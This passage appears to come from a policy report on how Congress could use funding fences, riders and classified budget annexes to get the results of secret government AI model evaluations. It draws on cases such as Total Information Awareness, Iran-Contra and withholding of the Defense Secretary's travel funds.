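Nearly all the orders in the Akin summary were in joint explanatory statements, in which House and Senate negotiators explain what they meant by a bill. These statements are report language, not law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), an agency had ended a health programme for disabled Native American children. Congressional committees had discussed the programme in their reports, but no appropriations law named it. The Supreme Court held that the agency could lawfully spend its lump sum on something else, because committees don't create a legal duty by writing how they expect an agency to use money. On that reasoning, a sentence about CAISI in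 an explanatory statement doesn't bind NIST unless the law itself adopts it.

Agencies usually follow report language anyway, because the members who wrote it will also write their next budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) calls the funding levels in committee reports "binding", which is a fair description of the custom. But the custom depends on officials caring what the members who write their budgets think, and an administration already fighting with Congress may not.

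Congress can give report language legal force by referring to it in the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft of the Commerce bill for 2027, does this for economic development grants, providing $357,765,000 for the purposes and in the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement. A similar clause could make an amount for CAISI, or an order for it to report, part of the law.

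### How a fence works

A fence keeps an agency from using some of its money until it meets a condition. *Public Law 108–199* (2004) barred the Agriculture Department from spending anything on reviews of whether contractors should take over its work. The ban applied until the Secretary sent both appropriations committees a report on contracting out. *Public Law 109–90* (2005) gave $340 million to US-VISIT, a system for recording foreign visitors, but withheld $159,658,000 of it (47%) under a condition involving the same two committees.

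The law has to state how much money it withholds, from which account, what the agency must deliver and to whom, and whether anyone can waive the condition. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't veto executive decisions without passing a new law. Congress can therefore withhold money until a committee *receives* a report, but a condition that withholds it until the committee *approves* the report is open to challenge. Presidents have used this ruling to weaken conditions they disliked. When George W. Bush signed the defence appropriations law for 2004, for example, he cited the ruling and announced that he would treat a section on committee requests for moving money as requiring only notification.

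The more money Congress withholds, the sooner the office feels the pressure. An office that spends evenly over the year has enough to ignore a fence around 25% of its money for nine months, but a fence around 75% leaves it short after three. If the withheld money expires at the end of the financial year, an office that holds out until then loses it for good. NIST's research money doesn't expire, so a fence there would only delay the spending.

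### The Defense Secretary's travel money

Congress recently fenced money to get information out of the Pentagon. In September 2025, American forces attacked a boat that they said was carrying drugs, then struck it again and killed two survivors. Legislators wanted the unedited video, so the defence authorization law for fiscal 2026 held back part of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he supplied it. Trump signed the law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Hegseth also had to submit a report on what the military had learned from the war in Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*, and quarterly reports that were already overdue, according to Deseret News (2025).

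Legislators were still asking for the full video in June 2026, Copp and Robertson reported in the Washington Post article *Senate targets Hegseth's travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack*. They wrote that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the spending limit. The hold appears to have been 25%, since they describe last year's measure as similar to a House proposal for that amount. If his office had spent evenly since October, it would have reached the limit around the end of June, about two weeks after the article. He also travels abroad less than his predecessors did. It's quite possible that the hold had not yet prevented any of his trips.

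Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) reported that Hegseth refused to release the footage publicly and showed it only to members of the two armed services committees. When senators watched footage at a classified briefing in December, they disagreed afterward about what it showed, mostly along party lines. A committee with its own copy could have watched it again and had its staff compare it with the official account. Congress gets much less from a viewing than from a copy, so a fence has to specify which one it requires.

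The Senate Armed Services Committee responded by proposing to withhold 75% in fiscal 2027. At an even rate of spending, the remaining 25% would run out after three months. The committee also lengthened the list of demands. It wanted footage of every boat strike, investigations into three strikes in Yemen and one on a girls' school in Iran, the military's investigation of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, and another overdue report on Ukraine. According to Military Times, the money would stay frozen until the committee received everything. An official determined to keep one item secret would then have no financial reason to hand over the others. It would be better to release part of the money with each delivery.

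Reports differ on whether the House version also restricted the travel money. Copp and Robertson wrote that it would restrict 25%, while Mediaite's *Senators Threaten to Freeze Pete Hegseth’s Travel Budget Over School Bombing Documents*, which relays a Politico article, said it had no such restriction. The proposal stalled in July, when Senate Democrats blocked the whole bill in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The bill was still unfinished when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

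Withholding an official's travel money has the advantage of inconveniencing the official, whereas cutting CAISI's budget would hurt scientists who had no say in the decision to stop publishing. The Senate bill's table of contents, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, lists a separate limit on travel by the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The weakness of such limits is that a senior official may accept a few cancelled trips to keep an embarrassing video private.

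In 2008, the House tried to put conditions on a much larger sum. Presidents can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, which leaves out most members of the intelligence committees. The House passed an intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2009 that would have withheld most of the money for covert action until officials had briefed every member of both committees, but it never became law. The bill shows that Congress can publicly put conditions on secret spending without revealing the amount, by withholding a percentage.

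### Total Information Awareness

The clearest example of both a fence and a ban on secret work comes from 2003. In 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, set up an office to build tools for predicting terrorist attacks. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran the office. Its main project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was meant to search government databases and personal records for suspicious patterns.

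Even the programme's size was hard to determine. The Pentagon put its cost at $10 million in fiscal 2003, which covered only the work of joining the parts into one system. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 projects under Poindexter's office, worth $137.5 million that year. A law cutting off "Total Information Awareness" could have stopped either amount, depending on how Congress defined the name.

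Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed the funding restriction. His first version, in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003*, gave the administration 60 days before funding stopped, but Congress settled on 90. The final text, reproduced in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, prohibited any agency from spending more on Total Information Awareness research unless Congress received a report in time. The Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence had to write the report together. It had to include a spending plan for each project, assess whether the system would work and how it would affect privacy, and list the laws that applied to the data.

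The President could waive the deadline, but only by certifying in writing both that submitting the report on time was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. The same section required a specific law and a specific appropriation before officials could use a finished component or transfer it to another agency. It made exceptions for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence on people who weren't "United States persons". Congress also extended the definition of TIA to successor programmes and to parts that had moved elsewhere.

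The condition was strict, but work continued while officials wrote the report. By March, DARPA had committed $7.4 million of the year's $10 million for integrating the system. Even if the report had never arrived, the cutoff in May would have saved at most about a quarter of the $10 million.

Congress received the report on 20 May 2003. In it, the Department of Defense (2003) called the programme "Terrorism Information Awareness". The condition worked in the narrow sense that Congress got the report. Funding continued, although many legislators still didn't want the programme.

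The Senate then voted to ban all spending on the program. The House would have let it continue using only data on people who weren't US citizens, according to Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003), and Pentagon officials lobbied to save it when negotiators reconciled the two bills. Wyden told Government Executive (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003) that the discovery of another project in Poindexter's office, a website for betting on terrorist attacks, had given him a further reason to push for a ban. Poindexter resigned in August.

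The Senate largely won. Section 8131 of the defence appropriations law for 2004 barred any agency from using money from "this or any other Act" for the programme, its components or a successor (Congressional Record, *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, 2003). The accompanying statement told DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately but let it keep four of the office's projects.

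But the ban exempted a programme in the intelligence budget that provided "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Although the ban was public, the programme was described in the classified annex, so only people with access to the annex could tell how much of TIA was exempt. That same week, Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed out that comparable research would continue elsewhere in government.

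When he signed the law, Bush (2003) argued in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* that the annex was not part of the Act and said he would treat the references to it as advice. He named four sections to which this applied, including section 8131. If the annex was only advice, it was doubtful that its description could bind the agencies that used the exception.

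Shane Harris's National Journal article *TIA Lives On* (2006) reported that two of the most important parts of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research group at NSA headquarters. The prototype that tied the system together was renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II, which built software to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail". The funding stayed intact, often under the same contracts. Harris drew on unnamed sources and documents, including an email from an executive at Hicks & Associates, which had a $19 million contract for the prototype. The email told subcontractors that a "new sponsor" would let them continue much of their work. A public Pentagon document also described Basketball in exactly the words that earlier contracts had used for the TIA prototype.

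Harris wrote that Congress had stopped TIA "in name only". That fairly summarizes what happened to those two parts, but it doesn't prove that anybody broke the law. The ban covered TIA's components at any agency, so moving them to the NSA's headquarters would not by itself have made them lawful. They had to fall within the exception, and the public can't check whether they did. Harris also found that the new sponsor may have dropped or reduced the privacy protections in the prototype, which DARPA had been developing in the open.

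A few weeks before the article, Wyden asked senior intelligence officials at a public hearing whether Poindexter's projects were continuing somewhere else. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, said he would like to answer in closed session. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* includes the exchange, and Harris said there that he presumed the private answer was yes. Wyden, who had led the campaign for the ban, may have suspected as much because he sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he couldn't get a public answer about whether the ban had worked.

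If Congress forbade the Commerce Department to run secret AI evaluations but made an exception for intelligence work, the department could hand the tests to the NSA, which already helps run the classified process. Congress could instead exempt only named projects, and require officials to tell the committees whenever they move staff, contracts or software into one of them.

### Iran-Contra and money from outside Congress

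Poindexter had been involved in a more serious evasion twenty years earlier. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration was arming the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress passed a series of restrictions on this support, named after Edward Boland, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" the Nicaraguan government. The administration said its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador, and continued supporting the Contras.

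In October 1984, Congress tightened the wording to bar the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from using their funds to directly or indirectly support military operations in Nicaragua. Officials then looked for people and money that the ban might not cover, since they no longer had to dispute the purpose of the aid.

The people involved worked for the National Security Council, which advises the President. A lawyer for a White House oversight board argued that the ban didn't apply to the council because it was not an intelligence agency. Much of the money came from abroad, including about $32 million from Saudi Arabia. Oliver North, a member of the council's staff, organised a private network to buy and deliver weapons. The network also received profits from secret American arms sales to Iran, and about $3.8 million of those profits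 went to the Contras. Poindexter, then the national security adviser, approved the diversion and later said he had not told Reagan.

The scheme became public in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales and Nicaraguan forces shot down one of the network's supply planes. The ban had not exposed the scheme. Congress controls money from the Treasury, but an official who can raise money elsewhere may not need to ask Congress for any. A jury convicted Poindexter in 1990 of obstructing Congress and related crimes, but an appeals court overturned the convictions because witnesses might have been influenced by testimony he had given under immunity.

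AI testing needs even less outside money, because companies already run many tests on their own models. If Congress forbade an agency to spend anything on secret evaluations, a developer could run the tests at its own expense and describe the results to officials in a meeting. The government would learn roughly what it wanted to know and spend little beyond the officials' salaries. A ban would therefore have to cover receiving results as well as paying for tests.

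### What researchers have measured

Jason MacDonald's *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (2010) analyses such conditions, known as riders, across annual appropriations bills, which gives a broader picture than a few dramatic cases can. He found that Congress uses riders more when it disagrees more with the executive over policy. That makes sense, because a President can veto a separate bill on one subject without much disruption, but vetoing an appropriations bill over one rider would also put other agencies' money at risk.

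In *The Constraining Power of the Purse* (2019), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower use the content of appropriations legislation to measure how much freedom it leaves the executive. They find that Congress leaves less when the two branches disagree, which suggests that legislators contest the terms of funding as well as the amount.

Both studies are better evidence of what Congress writes than of what officials do afterwards. A count of riders would include the Boland amendments and the ban on TIA as successful attempts to pass a restriction. Researchers also mostly can't use this method on secret programmes, because they aren't allowed to read the restrictions in a classified annex. The studies therefore can't show whether legislators write stricter conditions there because they know more, or looser ones because nobody outside will criticise them.

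### A specimen fence for the classified tests

Suppose Congress wanted the results of the classified benchmarking that the NSA and other agencies carry out under the June 2026 order. It could write:

> The Office of the National Cyber Director may not obligate more than 75 percent of the funds in this Act for its salaries and expenses until it gives the committees in subsection (b) the complete results of every evaluation that an agency has finished under section 3 of Executive Order 14409.

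To "obligate" money is to commit the government to paying it, for example by signing a contract. The National Cyber Director's office is a reasonable target because its budget is public, it advises on which models count as covered, and its head was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. But the NSA Director makes the designations. If he refused to release the results, Congress would be punishing another office for his decision. It could fence his office's money instead, but only through the defence bill.

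The other terms would need about as much care:

| Term | A workable choice | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Appropriations and Intelligence Committees of both chambers; every member and designated cleared staff may read | Officials brief two or three leaders and call it delivery |
| Form | A classified copy for the committees to keep, plus an unclassified summary | Officials show the results once and take them away |
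| Completeness | A list of every test, which an inspector general checks | Officials leave out an embarrassing test |
| Deadline | 60 days after enactment, then every quarter | One delivery releases the money for the whole year |
| Release of funds | A quarter of the withheld money with each delivery | Refusal on one item removes the reason to deliver the rest |
| Waiver | The President, in writing, for 30 days, with reasons to the same committees | A vague waiver lasts indefinitely |
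| Definition | The process and any successor, at any agency and under any name | Officials rename or move the programme |

With a hypothetical budget of $20 million a year, the fence would withhold $5 million and leave $15 million free. If the office spent evenly from 1 October, it would use up the $15 million at the end of June. If Congress passed the full-year bill at the end of March, the office could refuse to comply for another three months before it ran out of money. Withholding half would make the fence effective on the day the bill became law, because the office would already have spent its $10 million.

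A stopgap extension usually carries forward the previous year's conditions, so it wouldn't contain this fence unless Congress added it. The tests run since the summer may therefore remain hidden from most of the committees well into 2027, even if every member wants to see them.

A refusal would also do real harm. If nearly all of the office's money goes on pay, losing the last $5 million would mean sending staff home for the summer or dismissing some of them earlier, and their work includes coordinating the defence of government networks. If the White House was sure Congress wouldn't want that disruption, it could simply wait. Still, the fence is much more likely than a budget cut to get Congress the results, because officials can recover the money by delivering something they already have. The inspector general's check is probably the fence's most important term, because Congress could notice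 a missing report on its own but would need the check to learn that a test had been left out.

### A rider to protect CAISI's reports

Congress might also want to reverse the June halt directly. A rider could forbid any official to use money from "this or any other Act" to prevent, delay or alter the publication of a CAISI evaluation. The rider would need to cover other acts because the Commerce bill funds CAISI, while a different bill funds the White House officials responsible for the halt.

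An official can stop a publication with a phone call. The only money involved may be the official's salary for those few minutes, so a rider has to restrict the salary to have much effect. For years, Congress has renewed a rider of this kind that forbids agencies to pay an official who prevents federal employees from communicating with Congress.

That rider was tested after Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare health programme, threatened in 2003 to dismiss his chief actuary for giving Congress cost estimates of a bill to add drug coverage. The estimates were well above the official figure members were using. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the rider had barred the department from paying Scully's salary. But by then Congress had passed the bill, Scully had left the government, and Justice Department lawyers had argued that enforcing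 the rider in such a case would be unconstitutional. A salary rider may therefore not get information to Congress in time, though it can embarrass the official afterwards.

If the White House classified CAISI's reports, a rider on them would face another objection. Presidents claim a constitutional power to decide who may see national security information, and usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a nuclear submarine base, and then dismissed him. He appealed to a board that reviews the dismissal of federal employees, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the reasons for refusing the clearance. The Court also wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information "flows primarily" from the Constitution and exists apart from any explicit grant by Congress.

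Bush relied on this idea in 2003, without naming the case, when he objected to two sections that required notice to Congress before the Pentagon started certain new programmes, including highly restricted ones. He said the executive could usually give notice as a courtesy but might have to act without it in an emergency. In paraphrasing the Court, he left out the word "primarily", which made the President's authority sound more exclusive than the Court had described it.

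The usual reply is that *Egan* decided a much narrower question. The Court was interpreting federal employment law, and Congress wasn't asking for any information. Louis Fisher, a separation-of-powers specialist at the Law Library of Congress, made this argument in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009). The Court also wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which assumes that Congress sometimes can. Congress has legislated on secrecy for decades, for example in the Atomic Energy Act, which defines a category of secret nuclear information and sets rules for releasing it.

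At about the same time, the courts came close to deciding how far a rider can go. In late 1987 Congress forbade agencies to spend money enforcing certain secrecy agreements that employees with access to classified information had to sign. A district judge ruled in 1988 that this intruded on the President's power, but in *American Foreign Service Association v. Garfinkel* (1989) the Supreme Court set the ruling aside and told the judge to avoid the constitutional question if he could. The case therefore gives neither Congress nor the President a settled answer to apply to CAISI.

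Congress may not need to override classification to get ordinary CAISI reports published. The centre had been publishing its assessments, and an order to stop publishing them does not classify them. An official would find little support in *Egan* for withholding an unclassified score on a coding test. If the rider let officials remove classified passages, it would be fairly safe from the constitutional objection, but officials could then classify whole reports to avoid publishing them. If it required publication regardless of classification, a court might well side with the President, especially if a report described an unfixed flaw that attackers could use.

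A better version would let officials withhold classified passages from the public but require them to send the full report to the committees within, say, 14 days, with a written reason for each deletion. Congress has a stronger claim to see secret information than to publish it, since it has secure rooms and cleared staff and must decide whether to keep funding the work. Some Presidents would still regard sending the report as voluntary. Officials could also comply with the rider by telling CAISI to stop writing reports. To prevent this, Congress would also have to require, in the text of the law, a written assessment of every model the centre tests.

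## The secret part of the budget

Congress sets CAISI's budget in public, but it has to control the NSA's share of the testing through documents that most people may never read. That share may well grow. In August 2026 a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme.

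### From the request to the payment

The NSA could fund tests of AI models from either of two budgets. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, assembles the National Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that serves the government as a whole. The Pentagon runs the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports military operations.

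The agencies explain their requests to Congress in classified volumes called budget justification books, which describe each programme, its cost and the reasons for any change. The public has seen part of one set, because in 2013 the Washington Post published pages from a summary volume leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The pages showed that the NSA had requested $10.8 billion of a $52.6 billion national programme for that year.

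Committees then question officials about the books in closed hearings. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Scott, LaHood, Crenshaw Brief on FY26 Budget Posture Hearings* (2025) lists the NSA among the agencies that justified their fiscal 2026 requests this way. The Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee heard from Pentagon and intelligence officials at six hearings in May and June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

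After the hearings, the intelligence committees write an authorization bill, and the defence subcommittees write the appropriations bill that supplies most of the money. Each bill has a public text and a classified annex. Once both are law, the President's budget office releases the money in instalments, which the NSA can then use to hire testers or contract for computing power.

The public text of the appropriations bill gives exact figures for some spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft for fiscal 2027, which members had not yet voted on in mid-November, sets active-duty Army pay at $56,052,343,000. An outsider can't find a comparable figure for the NSA, let alone for its AI tests.

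### The public totals

Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026, ExecutiveGov reported, $4.8 billion more than the year before but about $3.8 billion less than the administration had requested. The Military Intelligence Program got $30.9 billion, bringing the total to $109 billion. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested about $132 billion for the two programs. Most of the increase would go to the military program, whose request rose to $50 billion.

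A 2007 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the amount appropriated for the national programme within 30 days of the end of the financial year, according to *IC Budget*, published by the Director's office. By then the agencies have had a whole year to spend it. The Director publishes the total request much earlier, usually before Congress has voted. No law requires the Pentagon to publish the military total, though it has released figures going back to 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

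There appears to be no public figure for what the NSA spends on AI benchmarking, and nobody could work one out from the totals. If the tests cost $10 million a year, the same as CAISI's appropriation, they would be less than a hundredth of 1% of the $109 billion. The published totals are rounded to the nearest $100 million, so the NSA could probably triple its spending on the tests without visibly changing the totals.

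### Why a taxpayer can't sue for the figure

The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of public money from time to time. William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, relied on this clause when he tried to get detailed accounts of the CIA's spending. He argued that a 1949 law was unconstitutional because it let the agency account for some of its money with only a certificate from its director.

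In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Richardson, a taxpayer, had no standing, the legal right to sue, to challenge the rules for reporting the CIA's spending. A person who sues normally has to show a particular injury, and Richardson shared his complaint with every other citizen. The Court had made an exception for some taxpayers who challenge how Congress uses its power to tax and spend, but the majority held that it did not apply because Richardson was challenging the reporting rules, not the spending itself.

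Richardson had argued that he couldn't vote sensibly without knowing what his representatives were paying for. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that if nobody could sue over the question, this suggested the Constitution left it to Congress and ultimately the voters. This is somewhat circular, because voters would have to judge spending they can't see. But the ruling is still an obstacle to a taxpayer who wants to see the NSA's benchmarking budget. The Court never decided whether secret accounts are constitutional.

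Someone who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue for them without showing a personal injury. In 1997, the CIA responded to such a lawsuit by disclosing that year's total intelligence budget, $26.6 billion. But the Act exempts properly classified information, and a judge would be much more reluctant to order the release of one programme's cost than of a total for a dozen agencies.

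### Section 504 of the National Security Act

Taxpayers cannot challenge secret spending in court, so the main legal control on it is a law that Congress passed, section 504 of the National Security Act. Under that section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Funding of intelligence activities*, an agency may spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress "specifically authorized" the money for that activity. The law allows a few exceptions. For example, an agency can use money that Congress authorized for a different intelligence activity if the new one has a higher priority and officials have notified the intelligence and appropriations committees.

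FindLaw's *Funding of intelligence activities* defines money as "specifically authorized" when the agency identified both the activity and the amount in a formal budget request, but only "to the extent that" Congress both authorized and appropriated the money for that activity. Congress can also fund an activity the agency never requested, if it both authorizes and appropriates the money.

In most other parts of the government, an agency can spend an appropriation even if no authorization names the programme. Section 504 gives the intelligence committees much more power, because the NSA can spend only the lower of the two amounts. Suppose the NSA requests $30 million for AI benchmarking:

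| What the intelligence committees' law does | What the appropriations law provides | What the NSA may spend |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizes the full $30 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Cuts the amount to $10 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| Refuses the request | $25 million | Nothing |
| Hasn't passed yet | $25 million, and treats it as authorized | $25 million for now |

A statement in the Senate's record on the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993) explains that only a statute can specifically authorize an activity, so notifying the committees and getting their agreement is not enough. The statement cites the Supreme Court's *Chadha* ruling on vetoes by Congress.

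The last row of the table shows the biggest gap. Defence appropriations laws have long included a sentence that deems their intelligence money "specifically authorized" for the purposes of section 504 until the year's intelligence authorization becomes law. Stopgap laws usually set section 504 aside as well. These provisions keep the agencies running when the intelligence committees are late, but the committees can lose their veto by failing to pass a bill. No intelligence authorization became law for fiscal years 2006 through 2009, and the agencies kept spending throughout.

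The committees can also authorize spending that they overlooked. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for fiscal 2026 describes an agreement that lets the agencies spend money "as requested in the President's budget" unless the secret schedule of amounts changes the request. If the NSA includes the benchmarking in its request, the committees approve it unless they find it in the justification books and decide to cut it.

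Legislators could not have found the classified process in the fiscal 2026 budget, because Trump created it months after the authorization became law. The NSA could have paid for its work that summer under a heading Congress had already approved, perhaps "artificial intelligence security", or with money moved from a lower priority. The definition of "specifically authorized" doesn't set how narrow an activity has to be, so the NSA can fit more new work under a broader description in the budget books.

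Officials could also argue that section 504 doesn't apply, because it covers only intelligence and "intelligence-related" activities. The NSA also protects the government's secret networks, and checking whether an AI model can break into a computer is arguably part of that job. The committees would probably disagree, but they could object only if they knew the NSA had made the argument.

### Whether an annex is law

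Suppose the annex for 2027 told the NSA to give the intelligence committees every benchmarking result within 30 days. Whether that order had the force of law would depend on which part of the annex it was in and what the public bill said about that part.

The annex to an intelligence authorization contains a table of amounts, called the Schedule of Authorizations, and a longer text with explanations and instructions. The public act authorizes the amounts in the schedule, which makes the schedule law. Nobody seriously disputes this, but people disagree about whether the longer text is also law.

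Dakota Rudesill, a law professor who has worked in the intelligence agencies and for a Senate committee, calls the binding parts of the annexes "secret law". *Classified Legislation* (Rudesill 2016) traces them to the 1970s investigations of intelligence abuses. Before then, appropriations committees explained in sealed letters what money was meant for which secret programme. In Rudesill's account, the investigations persuaded many people that Congress shouldn't rely on trust and private letters, so Congress began to put detailed directions in annexes, and refer to them in public laws, to restrain the security agencies.

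Rudesill counted 124 provisions, in 68 public laws passed over 36 years, that could reasonably be read as giving annexes legal force. About half incorporated an annex in whole or in part. Congress passed more such provisions between 2011 and 2015 than between 1977 and 1992. Some went far beyond budget figures. The defence authorization laws for 1991 to 2002, for example, incorporated their entire annexes.

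In 2015 Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at the Director of National Intelligence's office, disputed the newsletter Secrecy News's description of the annexes as legally binding. In a letter to the newsletter, which the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI* reprints, he wrote that only the schedule in an intelligence authorization has the force of law. He wrote that the remaining text has "no more force than any other committee report", though agencies ordinarily follow it out of respect for Congress. The newsletter accepted the correction. A congressional staff member agreed with Litt on the technical point but said the committees regard the text as "binding in practical terms".

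Litt seems right about the standard intelligence bill, and Rudesill's own account of its usual wording says much the same. But Rudesill's larger count shows that Congress can go further when it wants to. Like other report language, an order in the annex's text to hand over AI test results would become law only if the public bill referred to it. Congress could do that with a sentence such as this:

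> Funds for the program described under the heading "Artificial Intelligence Evaluation" in the classified annex are available only under the terms stated there.

A public sentence in the bill would reveal that the classified annex contained a condition, but not what the condition was. It would also help with a constitutional problem that Rudesill raises. A law has to pass both chambers and go to the President, and the public sentence would go through that process, while an annex by itself doesn't. A President could still claim that the annex was only advice, as Bush did in 2003 over the annex exception for Total Information Awareness.

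Even an order in the public text doesn't always get results. The intelligence authorization for fiscal 2025 required the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. In their explanatory statement for 2026, the committees complained that the group still didn't exist and that officials hadn't responded to repeated inquiries. Outsiders can read that complaint, but if the NSA ignored an order in the secret annex, the committees might have to complain in the next annex, where outsiders couldn't read it.

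### Who reads the annex

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee sends the report's annex to the President and to the appropriations committees of both chambers, and any senator may read it, subject to the committee's rules. The House and the defence committees similarly invite members to read their annexes in a secure room.

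Rudesill wrote that "few" members read the annex, although he gave no number. A member has to set aside time to read it in a room where ordinary phones and notes are restricted, usually without an aide who knows the subject, because most personal staff lack the necessary clearances. The committee's cleared staff can explain an entry, but they work for the two members who wrote the bill, the chair and the senior member of the other party. Members who find something wrong can't describe it to voters or to colleagues who haven't read the annex.

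A secret budget annex contains amounts and instructions, but no test results. It might show that the NSA has $30 million for AI security and has to deliver a report in March, but not that a model broke into a simulated power station. No annex has ever been published, even with the secret parts blacked out, so outsiders don't know even roughly how long a typical one is.

Committee members can try to change an annex while it is still in committee. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to the Senate's annex for fiscal 2027. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline. Wyden appealed, and the committee upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight, with every Republican in favor and everyone else opposed. The public report gives each senator's vote but not the subject of the amendments. Voters in Maine can therefore see that Susan Collins voted against hearing them,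 but can't tell whether they concerned AI, surveillance or something else, or judge whether she was right.

Members' choices are even more limited on the floor. Congress passed the intelligence authorization for 2026 as one of eight divisions of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which also covered military construction, the State Department and the Coast Guard. A member who had read the annex and objected to one line about AI testing would have had to vote against the whole bill, or persuade colleagues to change the line without telling them what it said.

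### Gold bars and a programme that may not have existed

A 2026 criminal case raises the question of whether anybody would notice if the money went somewhere else. The FBI alleges that David Rush, a former senior CIA officer, took home gold bars and millions of dollars in cash, according to WNYC's *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash*. The Daily Beast's *Secret Details of Trump Goon’s Link to Accused CIA Gold Grifter Exposed* reported that investigators found more than 300 bars, worth an estimated $40 million. Prosecutors allege that he accumulated them over five months, supposedly for a classified programme to keep the government running in an emergency, and that no such programme existed. Rush has claimed that the gold was for work expenses. No court had convicted him when those reports appeared.

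If the accusations are true, one officer obtained gold worth four times CAISI's yearly appropriation for something Congress had never authorized. Section 504 forbids such spending, but it doesn't give the committees a way to see individual payments. They approve descriptions and amounts in advance, then depend on the agency's accounts, its inspector general and its auditors to find out what happened to the money.

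The House Intelligence Committee (2026) cited the case when it approved its own fiscal 2027 authorization bill in July. The bill would forbid intelligence agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. It would also give the inspector general for the intelligence agencies law enforcement powers and put pressure on agencies that still haven't had the clean financial audit the law has required since 2014. These measures could make a fictitious testing programme harder to hide.

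An audit would do less about a real programme that tests badly. An auditor can confirm, for example, that the NSA paid a contractor $3 million to test a model and that the contractor delivered a report. But the accounts won't show whether the contractor used the right software around the model, or stopped when the results became awkward. To find that out, the committees need the report itself and somebody who can understand it.

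### AI testing in the 2026 and 2027 intelligence bills

Congress has already put some rules for AI testing in the intelligence authorization, though mostly for a different kind of test. Section 6603 of the law for fiscal 2026, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, or another official whom the Director chooses, to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks for safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness, among other qualities, in common uses such as machine translation and recognising objects in images. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test models before acquiring them.

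Section 6602 requires each agency to track how well its AI performs. The committees added in the explanatory statement that this should include real-world testing and rules for when to retrain or retire a system. They also thought agencies should evaluate a model's training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, before deciding whether to use it.

These rules are sensible for an agency buying AI, since an analyst who relies on a model to translate intercepted messages needs to know how often it gets them wrong. But the June order's benchmarking is meant to find out whether a company's new model would help somebody attack a network, whether or not an intelligence agency ever buys that model. A model could easily pass the buyer's tests and still be alarmingly good at helping attackers. Section 6603 also states that its new rules don't affect any agency outside the intelligence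 community, so they don't apply to CAISI. The section doesn't require anyone to send test results to Congress.

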